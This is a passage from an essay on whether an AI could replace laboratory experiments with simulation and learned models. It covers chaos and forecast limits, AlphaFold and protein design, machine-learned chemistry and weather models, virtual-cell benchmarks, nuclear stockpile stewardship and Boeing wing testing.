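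In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues connected a simulated network of 136 neurons to a simulated worm body, which wriggled towards food in a realistic zigzag. They based the neurons' electrical properties on recordings from five representative cells, and adjusted the strengths of the connections until the network's activity resembled the activity in real worms. That is progress, but the simulation reproduces only one kind of behaviour and includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons. The adjusted strengths may also differ from the real ones, because other combinations might produce the same movement.

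Work on fruit flies is more encouraging for the strong claim. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) had a wiring map for part of the fly's visual system but no measured connection strengths. They assumed that the circuit's purpose is to detect motion and trained a simulated version to do that. The trained network's predictions of how individual types of neuron respond agreed with 26 earlier studies. In effect, the assumption about the circuit's purpose replaced thousands of measurements. An AI could use this approach much more widely, although it would still need the wiring map and a good idea of what each circuit does.

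### Simulating a whole cell

In 2012 Jonathan Karr, Markus Covert and colleagues published the first simulation of a whole cell, the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which has only 525 genes. They used more than 1,900 measured parameters, such as the speeds of enzymes, from over 900 publications. Many of the measurements came from other bacteria, such as *E. coli*, so applying them to *M. genitalium* was an educated guess.

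The simulation then helped to find bad guesses. When Jayodita Sanghvi, Covert and colleagues removed genes from the simulated cell and from real ones, the growth rates sometimes differed. They used the differences to work out which enzyme speeds were probably wrong and what the right values should be, and laboratory tests supported the new values. They had to measure only a few enzymes because the simulation had narrowed down the candidates.

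Undiscovered parts are a problem even in a simpler organism. In 2016 the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a bacterium stripped down to 473 genes, and its scientists didn't know what 149 of them did. The cells also divided into odd shapes and sizes. A later version with 19 genes put back, JCVI-syn3A, divides normally. In 2021 James Pelletier and colleagues found that seven of the restored genes were needed for normal division, but only two had a known role in it. A simulation built only from the genes known to be involved in cell division would have lacked the other five.

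Zane Thornburg, Zaida Luthey-Schulten and colleagues have since simulated JCVI-syn3A in three dimensions through its full life cycle of about 100 minutes. In the 2025 version, the simulated cell copies its DNA, grows and divides, and its doubling time and typical RNA lifetimes match those of the real cell. Some of this agreement is less impressive because the team used microscope images to set how the cell grows and changes shape. They also had to estimate many reaction speeds or take them from other organisms.

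Larger cells need many more parameters. For *E. coli*, perhaps the most thoroughly studied organism, Derek Macklin, Covert and colleagues (2020) assembled about 19,000 parameter values from decades of publications and found that they contradicted each other. With the published speeds and quantities of the machinery that makes RNA and protein, the simulated cell could not grow as fast as real *E. coli*. But the simulation also led to predictions of how long certain proteins last, which the team then confirmed by experiment. So an AI that read the whole literature could probably correct some old measurements and predict some new ones, and Kelly was too pessimistic about how much is left to learn from published data.

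It might not need all 19,000 values either. In 2007 Ryan Gutenkunst, James Sethna and colleagues examined 17 models of biological systems and found the same pattern in every one. The predictions depended heavily on a few combinations of parameters and hardly at all on many others, which could change enormously without much effect. An AI could therefore measure whatever matters for its question and guess the rest. If it asked a different question, such as how the cell responds to a new drug, different parameters might matter. (Neural networks trained directly on cell data avoid the need for reaction speeds, but need a lot of measurements of their own.)

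### Why better data buys so little time

Someone could, at least in principle, measure every connection in the worm and every enzyme in the cell. Chaotic systems are a harder case, because small errors in the starting state grow exponentially. If the error starts at δ and grows at a rate λ, then after time t it is

δ × e^(λt)

The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ, such as the typical difference between two random days in the same season. Setting the two equal and solving for the time gives the forecast horizon,

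T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Suppose weather errors double every two days. Then λ is ln 2 divided by 2, or about 0.35 per day. If the starting temperatures are wrong by 0.1 degrees and a forecast is useless once it is wrong by 3.2 degrees, the error has to double five times, so the horizon is ten days. A faster computer doesn't improve the starting data, but making that data 1,000 times more accurate would add ln(1,000)/0.35, or about 20 days. To add another 20 days, the data would have to be a million times more accurate than at first.

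Heninger and Johnson (2023) describe this as logarithmic returns in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. Under the formula, forecasts for any date are still possible if the starting data are accurate enough, though this may be too optimistic for the weather.

### Is there a two-week limit on weather forecasts?

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that λ, the rate at which errors grow, isn't constant, because small features of the weather change faster than large ones. A storm system develops over days, while a small cloud can form and disappear within an hour. Errors in small clouds therefore grow very quickly, and then spread to larger features. More detailed observations remove the errors at one scale, but those at the next smaller scale grow even faster.

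The earlier rule for turbulence shows why this leads to a finite limit. Under Kolmogorov's argument, the time an eddy takes to turn over is proportional to its size to the power 2/3. An eddy half as large turns over in 0.63 times as long. Suppose that errors in eddies of one size spoil the forecast for eddies twice as large within one turnover of the larger ones. If a large eddy takes a time τ to turn over, errors that start in infinitely small eddies reach it after

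τ × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …) = 2.7τ

The sum is finite even though it has infinitely many terms. A forecaster who can observe eddies a thousandth the size of the large one has about 99 per cent of the maximum forecast horizon, so even perfect data would extend it by only about 1 per cent. Lorenz calculated a limit of about 17 days for the largest weather patterns. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) also attributes a finite forecast horizon to faster error growth at smaller scales.

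The exact limit is less certain. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week figure to a 1966 study of an early atmospheric model whose errors doubled every five days. It also notes criticism that Lorenz's 1969 model left out processes that matter in real weather. It cites a more recent estimate that starting data ten times more accurate than today's would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Other studies with detailed models found limits of about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

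Vonich and Hakim then tried to exceed the limit with GraphCast, Google DeepMind's neural network for weather forecasting. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, and calculated how to change the starting data to improve the forecast. They repeated this process many times. The adjusted data cut the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. In 61 cases where they adjusted the starting data to fit 32 days of weather, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by a common standard.

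Vonich and Hakim could not have made these forecasts in real time, because they needed the later weather to find the starting data. In the main set they used only the first 14 days of that weather, and the improvement lasted until about day 30. But by day 14, an ordinary forecaster could have started again from new observations. The adjusted data also helped much less in another neural network, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, where the improvement peaked at 21 per cent on day four. If the adjustments had simply brought the data closer to the real atmosphere, they should have helped both networks by similar amounts.

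In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting data alone and adjusted GraphCast. This improved the forecasts about as much as adjusting the data had, so researchers can't tell from a better fit whether the original error was in the data or in the model. Vonich and Hakim then accepted changes to the data only if they improved both networks' forecasts, which narrowed the gap between the two networks' improvements from 64 per cent to 10. Changes that pass this test are more likely to be real corrections. The method could help researchers infer what they failed to measure, but only after the weather has happened.

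Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) that neural networks for weather lack the rapid error growth Lorenz described, which is another reason to doubt that GraphCast has disproved his limit. In physics-based models, tiny errors grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, but they grow slowly in the networks because the training data leave out the small, fast features where the growth starts.

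The team tested this explanation on a simple artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. In a network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, errors grew at about one-eighth the rate they do in the system itself. A network trained on everything reproduced the fast growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. The published versions of Pangu-Weather showed a similar pattern. Forecasts from the version that uses 24-hour steps stayed useful for 9.3 days, while those from the version that uses one-hour steps stayed useful for 2.0 days and their errors grew much faster.

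Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that the networks forecast well partly because they learn the average effect of small features without inheriting their errors. This helps forecasting, but it means researchers can't use GraphCast to test whether small features limit forecasts of the real atmosphere. Nobody has yet made a real-time forecast of daily weather that stays accurate for a month.

### Pinball and superintelligence

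The AI Impacts series uses a simpler game to argue that a superintelligence would also face such limits. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, imagines a ball bouncing without friction between three round bumpers. Each has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and they are at least L = 5 centimetres apart. If the ball is off its expected path by a small distance x, it hits the curved surface at a point where the angle differs by at least x/R. The bounce doubles this difference, so by the next bumper the ball is off by at least

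2L/R × x = 5x

After 12 bounces the error has grown about 240 million times (5¹²). An error the width of an atom becomes 2.4 centimetres, enough to miss a bumper. Heninger argues that nobody can predict much further, because in quantum mechanics, the more precisely the ball's position is known, the less certain its speed is. With an aim accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, the prediction fails after three or four bounces. Making the aim a million times more accurate, to the width of an atom, adds only about nine more bounces.

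Heninger concluded that chaos limits how skilled a pinball player can be, because a player who can't predict the ball can't plan. Professional players' scores depend on staying out of the chaotic part of the table, and he noted that they do this by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it at ramps that return it safely. In the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, critics thought this undermined his conclusion, and one quoted a claim that professionals can keep a ball in play for days.

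Critics also argued that control can replace prediction. Suppose a camera measures the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre, and a magnet corrects its path after every bounce. The error grows to only about half a millimetre before the next correction, so the ball can follow a planned path as long as the system keeps working. One commenter argued that a controller can make up for poor predictions by reacting faster or pushing harder, and pointed to fusion reactors, where fast control systems hold a chaotic plasma in place without predicting its motion far ahead.

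That is a good answer to the claim that chaos makes a superintelligence powerless, but it doesn't support the claim that simulation can replace experiments, because a controller has to keep measuring the real system. It also has to stay connected, as a commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* observed, because a chaotic system stops following the plan once the corrections end. AI Impacts makes the same point about controlling the weather, which would require new adjustments every day. So an AI could build a machine whose exact behaviour it can't predict, but only if the machine includes the sensors and controls needed to correct that behaviour.

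Often a designer doesn't need to know the exact behaviour. In molecular dynamics, two simulations that start almost identically usually diverge within picoseconds (trillionths of a second), but chemists can still calculate how strongly a drug binds, because that depends on averages over many motions. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are predictable, and that a superintelligence might be better than people at finding them. But they point out that in some systems the statistics change unpredictably over time, and in others the statistics depend on how the system started.

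The series takes human brains as its most important example. According to AI Impacts, chaos in networks of neurons can make a simulated brain diverge from the original in less than a second, even if the copy is as accurate as physics allows. If that is right, an AI couldn't test a long conversation on a simulated copy of someone and count on the real person to respond the same way. But brains behave non-chaotically in some conditions. People also predict each other fairly well without simulating neurons, and to persuade someone, an AI would need to know only what usually works.

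*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that the argument would also apply to humans, who live among chaotic systems and still make successful plans. To show that an AI couldn't do much better, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world. Heninger and Johnson don't claim this, and they agree that many tasks leave plenty of room for improvement.

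Forecasting competitions suggest that prediction can improve too. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala accepts that prediction has real limits but sees no reason to think that humans are close to them. The paper's 2016 draft cites the Good Judgment Project, which asked volunteers to forecast political events. The best of them, known as superforecasters, were more accurate about events 300 days ahead than the other volunteers were about events 100 days ahead. They also beat professional intelligence analysts with access to classified data.

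The superforecasters didn't have better starting data than the other volunteers, so chaos can't explain why the others did worse. The superforecasters mostly broke questions into parts and considered more possible causes. Sotala notes that people can keep only about three causes in mind when they imagine how a situation will develop, while an AI might handle thousands. This is good evidence that better reasoning can get more out of existing data, at least in politics. But the superforecasters also relied on measurements. One of them had to predict whether scientists would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, years after his death. He began by reading a Swiss laboratory's report to learn whether polonium would still be detectable.

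## Can AI models trained on data replace costly simulation?

GraphCast forecasts the weather without solving the equations of fluid motion. Its designers trained a neural network on decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. A learned model takes far less computing to run than a simulation and is sometimes more accurate. How well it works depends on its training data and on how much the new case differs from that data.

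The copper rod can show this on a small scale. Suppose an engineer runs the simulation for rods 8, 10 and 12 centimetres long, and finds that after thirty seconds their middles are at 1.2, 6.6 and 16.3 degrees. She then fits a curve through the three results:

T = 6.6 + 7.5x + 2.2x², where x = (L − 10)/2

and L is the length in centimetres. Her formula has three adjustable numbers, while a neural network may have millions, but she has trained a model in the same sense. For an 11-centimetre rod it gives 10.9 degrees after a handful of operations, and the true answer is 11.0. For a 30-centimetre rod it gives about 300 degrees, although the rod started at 100 and has only been cooling. The true answer is 89.

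The source of the training data matters too. If the insulation leaks and the engineer trained her formula on simulations that leave out leaks, the formula will leave them out as well. If she trained it on thermometer readings from leaky rods, it would account for the leak even if she had never noticed one. Training on simulations saves computing but keeps the model error. Training can reduce that error too if someone takes measurements to train on.

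### AlphaFold

*Contra EY* quotes Yudkowsky citing AlphaFold 2 against critics who thought protein folding would need planet-sized computers. The critics had assumed a computer would need to follow the atoms as the chain folds. AlphaFold 2 predicts only the final shape, usually within minutes on one graphics processor. In a blind test in 2020, its median error in the position of a protein's backbone was about a tenth of a nanometre, less than the width of a carbon atom.

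DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 protein structures, which laboratories had measured over half a century. At a common estimate of $100,000 per structure, repeating those measurements would cost about $17 billion. AlphaFold also relies on the amino-acid sequences of related proteins from many species. If two distant positions in a chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one has to fit the change at the other. AlphaFold becomes much less accurate when fewer than about 30 related sequences are available.

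Yudkowsky is right that AlphaFold refuted the critics' estimate of the computing required. It also greatly reduced the need for measurement. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for some 200 million proteins, more than a thousand for every structure in the training data. But the 170,000 structures in that data had to come from experiments, so AlphaFold is much better evidence that computing can replace some experiments than that it can replace all of them.

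Sokolsky objects that predicting a protein's shape is a long way from designing a factory made of proteins. In 2022 he noted that AlphaFold gave only one stable shape per protein, although proteins change shape, for instance with acidity. He added that it couldn't handle complexes of several proteins, or proteins bound to metals and other small molecules. He expected an AI to need decades of laboratory experiments to fill such gaps.

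Researchers have narrowed all of them much faster than that. DeepMind had already released a version for complexes of several proteins in 2021. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, added DNA, RNA, metal ions and drug-like molecules. Boltz-2, which a group led from MIT released in 2025, estimates how tightly a small molecule binds to a protein. It comes close to the accuracy of the best physics simulations and is at least a thousand times faster. Microsoft's BioEmu, also from 2025, predicts the range of shapes that a protein moves between. Its training data included more than 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics, which would take Anton 3 almost three years to simulate.

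These newer models still make mistakes that a physics simulation would be unlikely to make. In 2025 Matthew Masters, Markus Lill and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 on an enzyme that binds the molecule ATP. On the computer, they replaced the amino acids that hold ATP in place with others that can't, but AlphaFold 3 still put ATP in the same pocket. Peter Škrinjar, Torsten Schwede and colleagues tested several such models on 2,600 complexes of proteins and small molecules that laboratories published after the models' training data ended. The models did well on complexes that resembled the training data and much worse on the rest.

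Designing new proteins is closer to what the mail-order machine would require. In 2023 Joseph Watson, David Baker and colleagues used a learned model called RFdiffusion to design proteins that would stick to five chosen targets, and 19 per cent of the designs did so in laboratory tests. In 2025 Martin Pacesa, Bruno Correia and colleagues reported an average success rate of 46 per cent with their program BindCraft, ranging from 10 to 100 per cent depending on the target.

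Suppose a machine needs 20 such parts, and each design has a 46 per cent chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 work at the first attempt is about one in five million. If the AI orders ten versions of each part, the chance that every part has at least one working version is about 96 per cent. But a laboratory still has to find out which versions work, and then whether they work together. That might take a few rounds of parallel tests, which is far less time than Sokolsky's decades.

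The physicist who made the band-gap argument added that a protein factory would also need properties that AlphaFold doesn't predict, such as a response to electrical signals. The designer would have to calculate these with a second uncertain model, starting from AlphaFold's uncertain structure.

### Copying quantum calculations

Chemists train neural networks to reproduce the results of density functional theory (DFT), the usual approximate method for electrons. Most of these networks give each atom an energy that depends only on the atoms close to it, and then add up the energies:

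E = v(atom 1 and its neighbours) + v(atom 2 and its neighbours) + …

where v is the network. Twice as many atoms take twice as much computing, compared with eight times as much for standard DFT. This makes it possible to run molecular dynamics at close to DFT's accuracy on systems far too large for DFT itself.

The computing goes into the training data instead. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of more than 140 million DFT calculations that Meta ran, mostly on its own servers while they were otherwise idle. The calculations cover 83 elements and systems of up to 350 atoms, and took 6.6 billion core-hours. The supercomputer LineShine would need about 20 days to run them if its cores were equally fast. Meta has released the data and several trained networks, so other chemists don't have to repeat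 the work.

Levine and colleagues left some kinds of chemistry out of the training data to test the networks on them. In one of the newer networks, force errors were more than six times as large for unfamiliar reactions as for ordinary molecules with unfamiliar formulas. Even a network that reproduced DFT perfectly would still have DFT's errors. Meta used the functional ωB97M-V, whose average error in reaction barriers is large enough to make a predicted room-temperature reaction rate wrong by a factor of ten.

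Comparisons with real materials show both problems. *UniFFBench* (Mannan, Bihani and colleagues, 2025) tested six networks on about 1,500 minerals with measured structures. Two networks completed every simulation, but two others failed on more than 85 per cent, for example because the predicted forces became so large that the simulated crystal flew apart. A run could become unstable even when its early errors were small. Even the best networks missed the measured densities by more than the 2 to 3 per cent that Mannan and colleagues consider acceptable.

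More training data improved stability much more than accuracy. Mannan and colleagues also tried two networks with much larger training sets. One was Meta's UMA, whose training data included an early release of OMol25 (*UMA*, 2025). Both networks completed all the simulations, but their densities were off by 5 and 7 per cent on average. UMA's predictions of one measure of stiffness were off by 79 per cent. Stiffness depends on how the forces change as the atoms move, and a network can get the forces roughly right while getting their rate of change badly wrong.

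Kellner, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Errors that matter*, use measurements to estimate the error that DFT passes on to networks trained on it. They trained networks on five versions of DFT and combined the predictions, weighted to fit measured properties of 222 molecules and 44 solids. A range of weights is plausible, and the resulting spread in the predictions estimates the error. On 21 liquids not used to set the weights, the combined predictions of density and structure were as accurate as those of the best DFT method available, and the spread was a useful guide to the actual errors.

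So an AI could use a few hundred old measurements to estimate how reliable predictions are for materials that nobody has measured. But the method can miss errors shared by all five versions, which are closely related. It also can't correct for physics that the networks leave out. Because each network models only interactions between atoms within 0.45 nanometres of each other, solid neon and similar crystals didn't form, and Kellner and colleagues had to remove them from the data.

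### Training on better calculations

Microsoft's Skala is a neural network that reduces DFT's model error instead of copying it. A chemist still runs a DFT calculation, but with Skala in place of the usual approximate functional. Luise, Huang and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 energy differences, nearly all from methods related to coupled cluster, which is more accurate than DFT (*Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, 2025).

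On a standard set of 55 tests, Skala's weighted average error is 2.8 kcal/mol, compared with 3.2 for ωB97M-V, the best of the conventional functionals in the comparison. Functionals of that accuracy normally need an extra calculation that makes them scale as N⁴ or worse, but Skala has the N³ scaling of simpler ones. Two popular functionals that include the extra calculation took three to six times as long as Skala on the part of the work where the methods differ.

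Skala's errors also grow outside its training data. On 183 small molecules whose electrons are fairly easy to describe, its average error in the energy needed to pull a molecule apart into atoms was 0.92 kcal/mol. Including 17 harder molecules, of a type missing from the training data, raised the average to 1.23, which implies an average error of about 4.6 on those 17. For the relative energies of different cages of 60 carbon atoms, Skala was off by 8.2 kcal/mol, compared with 2.4 for the old functional B3LYP. Skala does about as well as established functionals on transition metals, which are important in many catalysts and enzymes, but its training data included very little on them. Luise and colleagues say that producing accurate training data for the most strongly interacting electrons will require new scientific advances.

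Still, among learned models, Skala best supports the strong claim. Its training data came from calculations, and Luise and colleagues found that, within ordinary chemistry, adding more varied data kept making it more accurate. An AI could continue that work without a laboratory by buying computing time. It could then run Skala on larger molecules and use the results to train faster networks like Meta's, whose training data would then contain smaller errors. Programmers are already adapting Skala to materials. *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K* (2026) builds it into a program that handles solids and liquids as well as single molecules.

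### Weather forecasts and record heat

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts made by combining observations with a physics model. The physics model fills in the places and times that nobody observed, so the AI models depend on both simulation and measurement. Once trained, they can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor, while a conventional system needs a supercomputer.

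They are also often more accurate. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two Google networks with the European Centre's physics-based system on land temperatures in 2022. Each system makes a set of forecasts to show the range of weather that might follow. Wessel and colleagues also tested the physics forecasts after a simple statistical correction based on past errors, which is closer to what weather services issue.

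| Forecast | Better overall than raw physics, three days ahead | Better at predicting record heat, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | – | – | 39–45% |
| Physics, corrected | 14% | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 17% | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 24% | 9–17% |

The last column covers forecasts from half a day to five days ahead. The corrected physics forecasts missed about as few records as the networks, which suggests that part of the networks' advantage comes from removing the physics model's systematic errors. But the correction also made the physics forecasts predict records too often, and the networks still scored better overall.

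These results contradict an earlier finding. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues reported that GraphCast and two other networks underestimated both how often heat, cold and wind would break records and by how much, and that the networks did worse than the physics model. They concluded that such networks are poor at predicting weather outside their training data, as one would expect from the 30-centimetre rod.

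But Zhang and colleagues tested networks that give a single forecast, and training such networks favors predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a town's record is 40 degrees, and tomorrow will be either 36 or 42 with equal probability. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 39, so a perfectly trained network would never predict a record. If researchers then look only at the days that reached 42, the network will always have been 3 degrees too low. A single run of a physics model would predict 42 about half the time and look better on those days, but it would also give false alarms.

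Scores for single forecasts depend heavily on how a researcher weighs misses against false alarms. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that the physics model predicts records far more often than the networks do. It therefore usually scores better than they do when researchers count only the extremes that happened, and usually scores worse when they penalise false alarms more heavily. After correcting for this, the study found all the forecasts similarly informative. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied a similar correction and found that GraphCast and another network, FuXi, were the most informative in most settings, including for records.

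In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) checked whether the advantage disappears as the weather gets further from anything in the past. They compared the physics system with four networks that produce sets of forecasts, scoring how well each predicted when the weather in 2022 would break local records from 1979 to 2021, and by how much. The scores also covered times when no record fell, so false alarms counted against a model. Wessel and colleagues had used records up to 2017, so the newer networks might have trained on later, hotter days. The networks did better on heat and cold in almost every comparison, and for heat their lead grew as the records were broken by larger margins. For wind, their lead shrank with more extreme records and with longer forecasts. Van Velthoven and colleagues also warn that the ranking of models can reverse depending on which dataset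 is used to represent the true weather.

Weather that breaks a local record may still resemble something in a network's training data, because similar weather may have happened somewhere else. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues retrained a weather network after deleting strong tropical cyclones from its training data. When they deleted these storms everywhere, the network couldn't predict the strongest ones. When they deleted them from only one ocean, it could still predict some of the strongest storms there, because it had trained on strong storms elsewhere. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three networks trained without such deletions on 178 tropical cyclones. The two that weather services could use in practice beat the physics system by a larger margin near cyclones than over the globe as a whole.

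A much warmer climate would differ from the training data in every region. Google's NeuralGCM, which combines a learned model with equations of fluid motion, gave plausible results when Dmitrii Kochkov, Stephan Hoyer and colleagues warmed the simulated sea by one or two degrees, but not when they warmed it by four. Nobody can measure the weather of such a climate in advance, so training data for it would have to come from simulations and would include the errors those simulations make about clouds.

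### Slow solvers and simple baselines

Researchers test weather networks against one of the best simulation programs in the world, but researchers in other fields have often compared their networks with something easier to beat. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 76 papers claiming that machine learning solved equations related to fluid flow better than a standard numerical method. In 60 of them (79 per cent), the standard method used for comparison was weak. McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers rarely publish negative results.

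A common mistake is to compare a fast, rough network with a slow, precise simulation. Suppose a network solves a two-dimensional flow 1,000 times faster than a simulation on a fine grid, but its errors are as large as the simulation's would be on a grid ten times coarser. The coarser grid has a hundredth as many points and needs a tenth as many time steps, so the simulation would also run 1,000 times faster on it, and the network would have no speed advantage at equal accuracy.

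The review covers work up to 2024. The weather results show that learned models can pass a harder test. Wessel and colleagues, for example, compared them with corrected physics forecasts. But a claimed speed-up means little unless the researchers compared the network with a good conventional program at the same accuracy.

The same problem appeared in biology with "virtual cell" models, neural networks that predict how a cell will respond when someone alters its genes. Unlike the whole-cell simulations of bacteria, they don't solve equations for each reaction. Researchers first train them on measurements of gene activity in millions of cells, usually unaltered ones, and then on a smaller number of experiments in which biologists switched particular genes on or off.

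Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders published a test of seven such models in *Nature Methods* in 2025. The models had to predict the effect of activating two genes at once, after training on cells with each gene activated alone and on some of the pairs. The test compared them with a baseline that simply combined the two separate effects. If activating gene A doubles the activity of a third gene, and activating gene B triples it, the baseline predicts a sixfold increase for both. None of the seven models beat it. The models also had to predict the effect of altering a gene that had not been altered in the training data. None consistently did better than a simple linear model, or than predicting the average effect of the other alterations.

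The type of training data seemed to matter more than the amount. The linear model improved considerably when trained on experiments that altered genes in a different kind of cell, but only slightly when trained on millions of unaltered cells. Biologists can't determine which gene controls another just from knowing that the two tend to be active together.

Supporters replied that the test was unfair to the models. Altering one gene barely changes the activity of most others, so a model that always predicts the average scores well without identifying any particular effect. Henry Miller and colleagues argued in late 2025 that with better-designed scores, some neural networks beat baselines that ignore which gene was altered. That is a weak standard, however, and good scores are hard to design. The Arc Institute, a biology research institute in California, ran a public contest in 2025 in which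 some entrants found that exaggerating their predictions could raise their scores without making the predictions more accurate.

The Arc Institute trained its own model, State, on data from more than 100 million altered cells and about 170 million unaltered ones. The institute reported that State was much better than simple baselines at predicting how a familiar alteration would affect an unfamiliar type of cell. That could save many experiments, since biologists could test a drug on a few types of cell and predict its effect on the rest. Predicting the effect of an alteration that nobody has tried in any cell is harder, and it is closer to what an AI would need to do to cure a disease without experiments.

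### Where the training data can come from

Of the three obstacles to simulation, learned models are best at removing the long computing time, as AlphaFold, Meta's networks and the weather models do. They remove model error only when their training data are more accurate than the simulation they replace, as is true for Skala and, to some extent, for the weather models. They can also fill gaps between measurements. AlphaFold, for example, learned from 170,000 known protein structures and predicted 200 million. None of the virtual-cell models has yet filled such gaps reliably for genes that haven't been tested in experiments.

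An AI could make the most progress without experiments where it can calculate its own training data. It can do this for small molecules, and more computing power would extend the range of molecules. No simulation is accurate enough to produce data on the effect of switching off an unstudied gene in a human cell, so researchers have to switch off genes in real cells and wait to see how the cells respond.

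## Where has simulation already replaced experiments, and what did it take?

The United States conducted its last nuclear explosive test on 23 September 1992, and its laboratories have since vouched for the stockpile using simulation and smaller experiments. Companies that make aircraft, chips and drugs have dropped many of their tests, but not all. One racing team gave up wind tunnel testing entirely, then reversed the decision. These groups had very different amounts of past data to check their simulations against, which affected how much testing they could safely give up.

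### Nuclear weapons

Before 1992, according to the Department of Energy (2017), the laboratories repeatedly designed a weapon, exploded one, and applied what they learned to the next design. When the explosions stopped, scientists divided a weapon's operation into a sequence of steps. They studied each step with computer models and with experiments that don't produce a nuclear explosion, then combined the steps in large simulation codes. Physics Today's *The big science of stockpile stewardship* describes this as a move from confidence based on explosive tests to confidence based on validated simulation.

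The scientists knew most of the physics and had an unusually large set of old test results. The United States conducted 1,054 explosive tests between 1945 and 1992, by the government's count (Congressional Research Service, 2025). If a code can't reproduce those results, something in it is wrong, so scientists can find a good deal of model error without a new explosion. The weapons in service also come from designs that the laboratories tested before 1992, so the codes usually only have to predict the effect of a small change, such as an ageing part or a replacement made by a different process.

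The old tests are less helpful on ageing because there were no forty-year-old versions of these weapons to test, so scientists have had to study ageing separately. In 2006 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reviewed measurements of old plutonium and of samples made to age faster. It concluded that the plutonium in most types of weapon would last at least a century.

The laboratories decide whether a calculation is good enough by comparing the margin by which a component should work with the uncertainty in the prediction. They still measure real parts to keep that uncertainty small. Brandon Williams, who runs the National Nuclear Security Administration, told the Senate in May 2026 that his agency carries out more than a thousand non-explosive tests a year, according to *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*, a report by the Russian state news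 agency TASS. Some are "subcritical" experiments in Nevada, which use plutonium but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. NTI's *How the U.S. Maintains Its Nuclear Arsenal*, by a former chief scientist of the agency, adds that staff continuously inspect weapon parts and that the President receives an assessment every year.

The programme also still needs full-scale tests of new equipment. *The US Is Building a New Truck for Nukes* (Lee, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Sandia National Laboratories used rockets to drive a new nuclear-weapons truck into a barrier with mock weapons on board. It was the second and last such crash. Engineers will use the data to build a simulation of many other kinds of crash, which will replace most of the other possible tests.

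In October 2025 President Trump reopened the question of explosive tests by ordering the United States to restart nuclear testing after 33 years of what Axios' *Why the U.S. stopped testing nuclear bombs* (2025) calls a voluntary moratorium. In March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told senators that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like. He also repeated the accusation that Russia and China had secretly conducted explosive tests, which both deny, and said this put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage" (Reuters, carried in Newsmax's *State Dept*, 2026). In May the energy secretary, Chris Wright, testified that there was still no technical need to test, although the President might have other reasons.

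Some supporters of testing distrust the simulations. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser, wrote in 2024 that the country should test new weapons in the real world, not only with computer models. Experts quoted in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) replied that other countries would then test too and catch up. China has conducted only 45 tests and the United States about a thousand, so China would learn far more from each new test than the United States would.

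The case for simulation is weaker for the new weapons O'Brien had in mind. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* says some analysts worry that new warhead designs could lead to demands for explosive tests. For its next submarine warhead, the W93, the National Nuclear Security Administration plans to avoid this by basing the nuclear components on designs already in service or previously tested.

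### Airliner wings

Boeing has greatly reduced the number of wing designs it tests in wind tunnels. It tested more than 50 for the 767, which first flew in 1981, and expected to test no more than a dozen for the aircraft that became the 787, according to Boeing (2003). Boeing (2004) puts the earlier figure at up to 60, and slides from Boeing (2008) give 77 wings for the 767 and 11 for the 787. The 767 figures differ, perhaps because Boeing counted small variations differently, but all of them imply a fall of around 80 per cent or more.

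Designers now test most shapes in computational fluid dynamics (CFD), the simulation of flowing air or liquid, and build physical models of only the promising ones. The equations of airflow are well known, but the versions that Boeing has enough computing power to solve use formulas fitted to experiments. The company can compare the results with decades of wind-tunnel and flight data on wings of broadly similar shape.

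Wind tunnels don't reproduce flight exactly either. When developing the 777, engineers tested models at Reynolds numbers of 3 to 16 million, but the aircraft cruises at 40 to 50 million, so they had to extrapolate. A simulation that replaces a tunnel test only has to be as accurate as the tunnel, which is easier than predicting flight exactly.

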